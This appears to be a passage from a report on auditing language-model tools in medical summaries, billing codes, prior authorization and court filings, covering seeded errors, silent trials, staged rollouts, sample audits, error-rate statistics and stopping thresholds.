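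The seeded errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because frequently finding errors keeps reviewers alert. Someone with the list of seeded errors must remove any that reviewers miss before the document reaches a patient or a court. A hospital could avoid that risk by using copies of old cases, but its doctors would then be checking summaries for patients they don't know.

Staff may resent being secretly tested with planted errors, but telling them about the tests could make them check more carefully than usual. One solution is to tell them and keep planting errors permanently. The measured catch rate would then reflect normal work, and the planted errors might help keep reviewers alert.

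### Defining harm and measuring current work

Before anyone looks at the model's output, the organization should write down which errors count as harmful. Otherwise, trivial errors can obscure serious ones. In a summary, a harmful error might be one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which Asgari and colleagues classed as major. In a brief, it might be one that would mislead the judge about the law.

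*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an app in which cancer patients record symptoms and medicines. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote summaries for clinicians, and a Mistral model graded 103 of them, giving some very low marks for completeness. When Ahmad and colleagues read the low-scoring summaries, they found that the only thing missing from most of them was the patient's name after the first sentence.

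Clinicians from a London hospital reviewed summaries from the same app and reported apparent dosing errors, which turned out to involve medication information the model had never received. Ahmad and colleagues, who work for the app's maker, could fairly say that the model had not misread anything. But a deployment-level evaluation should count the missing information as an error, because a doctor who relies on the summary faces the same danger whatever the cause.

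The next step is to measure current human work, using the same definition and auditors. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, recommends taking this baseline before deployment. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a clinician's note contains at least one error and four omissions on average.

Whether a tool reduces harm depends on how often doctors let harmful errors through without it. The 240 escaped errors in the example are 1.2% of summaries. If the doctors' rate without the model was 1.5%, or 300 a year, the model prevents about 60. If their rate was 0.5%, the model adds 140. A hospital that doesn't measure this rate before deployment may never be able to, because once everyone uses the tool, nobody writes summaries without it.

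An evaluation should compare the model's work with human work, but shouldn't assume the human work is correct. The studies of billing codes found that two expert teams can code the same visit differently, so auditors should judge both the model's codes and the human coder's against the note, without knowing which are which.

### Running silently beside human work

In a silent trial, the model works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. For example, a billing tool codes the same visits as the human coders, and the clinic bills only the coders' version. An insurer's tool gives a recommendation on each prior authorization request, but the clinician decides without seeing it.

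*Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) explains that silent trials also test whether the software fits the local systems and workflow. For example, the summarizing tool may work well on exported records but fail in the hospital because laboratory results arrive there in a different format. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, no formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* adds that they have received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical studies. All three sources cover medical AI in general, so much of their evidence may come from predictive algorithms.

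A silent trial can measure the error rate of the drafts but not the share of errors that doctors catch, because no doctor is reviewing the drafts under normal pressure. The hospital can measure that share only once staff begin to use the tool.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad tool can hurt. Stanford gave ChatEHR, its tool for asking questions about patient records, to 15 users in January 2025 and to about 150 by June. It opened the tool to about 7,000 clinicians in September, after Shah and colleagues presented the pilot's error rates to the hospital's executives.

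Two earlier Stanford pilots show why each task needs its own trial. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, physicians judged two thirds of the model's pre-visit summaries usable. Nurses who reviewed model-written summaries of their shifts found only one in eight usable.

A staged rollout can also provide a fair comparison if the organization chooses the order at random, since the departments still waiting serve as a control group. Hospitals rarely seem to randomize the order. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a university health system that gave an AI scribe to 31 physicians for two months and then to the rest in four waves. The physicians chose whether to use it, so users may have differed from non-users in other ways.

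A pilot also has to be long enough. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some clinicians complained that their hospitals' trials of AI scribes had left too little time to assess the tools. If a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 summaries, a pilot with 500 summaries has only a 39% chance of containing at least one.

The number of drafts that staff accept is a poor measure of success, because a draft that nobody read would count as accepted just as an excellent one would. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians accepted 58% of a scribe's outputs without changes in a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service. Deliberately inserting errors into some drafts could help show whether staff are reading them.

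### Auditing samples

Once the tool is in use, auditors should regularly compare a random sample of finished documents with the full records. This directly measures the errors that review missed. If auditors find a harmful error in 6 of 500 summaries, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.6%. For a hospital with 20,000 summaries, that interval means about 110 to 520 summaries with a harmful error.

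User feedback is not enough to evaluate a deployment. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rated its answers, and two thirds of the ratings were positive. When Shah and colleagues used an automated method to check a 10% sample of conversations, about half of the summaries in the sample contained two or more claims that the record did not support.

Feedback can also be one-sided by design. Another Stanford tool identifies patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agreed with 81% of its suggestions. They rated only patients the tool had flagged, so this figure doesn't measure how many suitable patients it missed. To find that out, auditors would also have to review some unflagged patients.

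Auditors often disagree about individual errors. In the Belgian test of GPT-4o summaries, Deschepper found a median kappa of only 0.36 between pairs of clinicians, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It is therefore safer to have two people audit each document and a third settle their disagreements, as Asgari and colleagues did.

A language model can read far more documents than people can, but evaluators need to check its grades against human grades. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared 11 models with a clinician on 50 discharge summaries. The clinician rated the summaries 79.0% complete on average, while the models' averages ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%. A model with a plausible average could also disagree with the clinician about which items were missing.

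A reasonable compromise is to have a model flag suspicious summaries for people to read first. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged summaries to find errors the model missed. To estimate the overall error rate, the hospital must weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all summaries, because the flagged group will contain more errors than usual.

### When an audit finds nothing

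A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hospital that checks 300 random summaries and finds no harmful errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If it produces 20,000 summaries a year, up to about 200 of them could still contain harmful errors.

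The rule shows how much evidence is needed to support a claim of a very low error rate. Texas challenged one such claim in its 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies. At least four major hospitals in the state were using the company's software. According to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024), the company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000."

The announcement doesn't specify whether the figure refers to summaries. If it does, the company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support the figure at 95% confidence. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. This assumes the auditors would notice every severe hallucination. If they noticed only half, they would need to check about 600,000 summaries and find none.

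Pieces had plenty of summaries to sample, having recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company stood by its claims. It said that the industry lacked a system for classifying how dangerous a hallucination is, and that it was developing one. The lack of such a system matters because a company that defines "severe" narrowly enough can report a very low rate of severe hallucinations while doctors still see many errors they would call serious.

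### Estimating what the auditors missed

Auditors miss errors too, and a second auditor can help estimate how many. Suppose two people independently check the same summaries. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second auditor found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, her 24 imply a total of 40:

estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

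Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that when one auditor finds an error, the other is no more or less likely to find it. This assumption fails when some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose the 40 errors are the ones visible in the typed notes, and another 40 omissions concern facts in scanned letters that neither auditor opened. The estimate would still be 40, when the true total is 80. It would also be too low if the auditors talked to each other or used the same software to highlight suspicious sentences.

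The estimate of missed errors can also be too high. If one auditor concentrates on drugs and the other on dates, their lists will overlap little even if together they miss almost nothing. Disagreement about what counts as an error has the same effect, so a third person should remove false alarms before anyone calculates the estimate.

Hidden errors in summaries are often omissions, so it is safest to treat the audit's error estimate as a minimum. The hospital can make the estimate more accurate by giving the auditors different starting points. For example, one could read the summary first, while the other lists the essential facts from the record before seeing the summary.

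### Measures for each task

The same statistics apply to every task, but the auditors count different things:

| Task | Errors to count | What to check against | Sign of one-sided drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Nonexistent cases, false quotations and misstated holdings, per filing | Full text of every cited decision | Unfavorable decisions left out more often than in lawyers' own drafts |
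| Billing | Unsupported codes and missing codes, with the money lost or gained | The note, and the recording if there is one | Disagreements with human coders mostly raise the bill |
| Prior authorization request | Misstated treatments, dates and test results | The patient's chart | Errors mostly make the patient appear to qualify |
| Prior authorization decision | Wrong denials, wrong approvals and days of delay | The full file, reviewed by an independent clinician | Old requests get more denials after an update |
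| Summary | Harmful omissions, misstatements and fabrications | The full record | Omissions fall more heavily on one group of patients |

A law firm should count errors per filing as well as per citation, because a court can reject a whole brief over one invented case. An insurer should sample approvals and unappealed denials as well as appealed ones, because it can learn little about the first two from appeals.

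Drift needs a different test, because each output may be defensible on its own. Suppose coders recode 400 visits without seeing the tool's codes and choose a different visit level for 60 of them. Random differences would split about 30 each way, so if the tool chose the higher level in 45 and the lower in 15, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. At $40 each, the net 30 visits coded higher add $1,200, or $3 per visit sampled. At that rate, a group with 600,000 visits a year would bill $1.8 million more.

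This calculation shows the direction and size of the drift, but not which codes are correct. The human coders may have been billing too little. Independent auditors should judge the 60 disputed visits without knowing which code came from the tool, ideally using recordings of the visits.

A hospital can test a summarization tool by changing one detail in a set of records and comparing the summaries, as Rickman did with gender in the study of social care notes. It can test insurers' tools and coding tools in a similar way by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as how urgently a letter is worded.

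### Monitoring changes and stopping

An evaluation's results apply to the version of the system that was tested. When Asgari and colleagues rewrote their prompt and note template, major omissions across 25 consultations fell from 24 to 10. Having the model list the facts first raised major unsupported statements from 4 to 25, and they abandoned that change. Neither change involved a new model, so a hospital's contract should require the vendor to announce changes to its prompts as well as its models.

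Stanford keeps a set of test cases with expert answers for each automated task and reruns them whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. Staff also retrieve some of the test patients' records again, which can reveal changes in a data feed even when the model is the same. Fixed test cases work less well for open-ended questions, and Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use of the chat tool.

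New rules also require a new test. When ICD-10-CM changes in October or an insurer revises its coverage criteria, some of the expert answers become wrong, so a tool that still scores 95% on last year's answers may be applying the old rules.

Small test sets can miss large changes. A hospital comparing two versions of a system would need about 1,900 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%, if the two sets of drafts came from different patients. Running both versions on the same records usually requires fewer.

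The organization should choose a stopping threshold before the release, while nobody depends on the tool or has to defend buying it. Suppose a hospital accepts an escaped error rate of 1.2% and audits 250 finished summaries a month. It expects to find three harmful errors and decides to pause the tool if auditors find eight or more. At that rate, chance alone would cause a pause in about 1% of months. But if the true rate doubled, auditors would find eight or more in only about one month in four.

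Counting errors over several months makes a rise in the error rate easier to detect. With a threshold of 17 errors over three months, false alarms would be about as rare as with the monthly threshold, and the hospital would detect a doubled error rate about 62% of the time. The three-month result takes longer to arrive, so the hospital could use both thresholds. Some single events should also be enough to pause the tool, such as an invented case in a filed brief or an omission that seriously injures a patient. The plan should name the person who can order the pause, and enough staff must still know how to do the work without the tool.

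### Evidence, privacy and cost

A deployment can't be evaluated if the evidence hasn't been kept. In its July 2026 report on AI for medical notes and coding, GAO found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy. It also warned that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks. GAO reports one developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy for codes at a five-hospital system but doesn't say which measure the developer used, and the choice of measure can greatly change a coding score.

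An auditor needs:

- the recording, chart extracts or search results that the model received
- the prompt, the settings and the version of the model
- the draft before anyone edited it
- the reviewer's changes and the time spent on them
- the final document and any later corrections

Each item lets auditors check something different. With only the final note of the knee patient's visit, an auditor can check whether the note supports a 99214 but not whether the doctor dealt with her blood pressure. Without the unedited draft, nobody can tell whether a summary was correct from the start or a doctor fixed it. If the hospital keeps the drafts, auditors can compare the errors in them with the reviewers' changes and estimate the catch rate from real errors, so the hospital would depend less on seeded ones.

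Keeping every recording and prompt puts privacy at risk. Recordings contain remarks that patients never expected anyone to store, and GAO notes that patients may not always know they are being recorded. A data breach would expose all of those remarks. Law firms have a similar problem, because their prompts can contain clients' secrets.

The best compromise is probably to keep the drafts, edits and version numbers for every document, since they add little to what the record already contains, but to keep recordings for only a random sample of visits. Patients would have to agree. Software should select the sample at the time of the visit, before anyone knows whether the note is wrong, and the hospital should delete the recordings after the audit. But a patient who disputes a note from outside the sample would have no recording to support her.

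Sampling also keeps the workload manageable. The medical students who marked errors for Hegselmann and colleagues took 21 minutes per summary. At that pace, two auditors would need a combined 14,000 hours to each check all 20,000 summaries, but only 350 hours for a sample of 500. Full hospital records are much longer than the texts those students read, so the real figures would be higher. Auditing everything makes sense only when errors have very serious consequences and are quick to check, as with the citations in a brief.

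*Beyond Time Saved* advises smaller hospitals to choose feasible measures and collaborate with others. At a minimum, it recommends assessing how well clinicians communicate, for which existing patient surveys would be enough, but a survey won't reveal that a summary left out a blood thinner. Ten clinics with the same product could each audit 50 summaries and combine the results. The combined results would provide some useful information about the product, although they could hide one clinic where nobody reads the drafts.

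### Reporting incidents

Audits of a few hundred documents will miss rare failures, so staff also need an easy way to report them. Reports are most useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody thought to test. A hospital can add each reported error to its test cases and seed similar ones later. Staff should also report near misses, which are errors a reviewer caught in time, because they reveal the same weaknesses without an injury.

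Public incident collections serve a similar purpose, but their entries vary in reliability. The OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* draws on news articles, and AI generated its summary and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The entry attributes the errors to AI and doesn't mention those the firm thought people had at least partly caused. The firm's letter is a better source for studying how the failure happened.

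A collection of reports, like the lists of false citations, cannot provide an error rate. If a hospital receives two reports one year and 40 the next, the tool may have become worse, or the staff may have started to check it properly. The random audit can help determine which of these happened.
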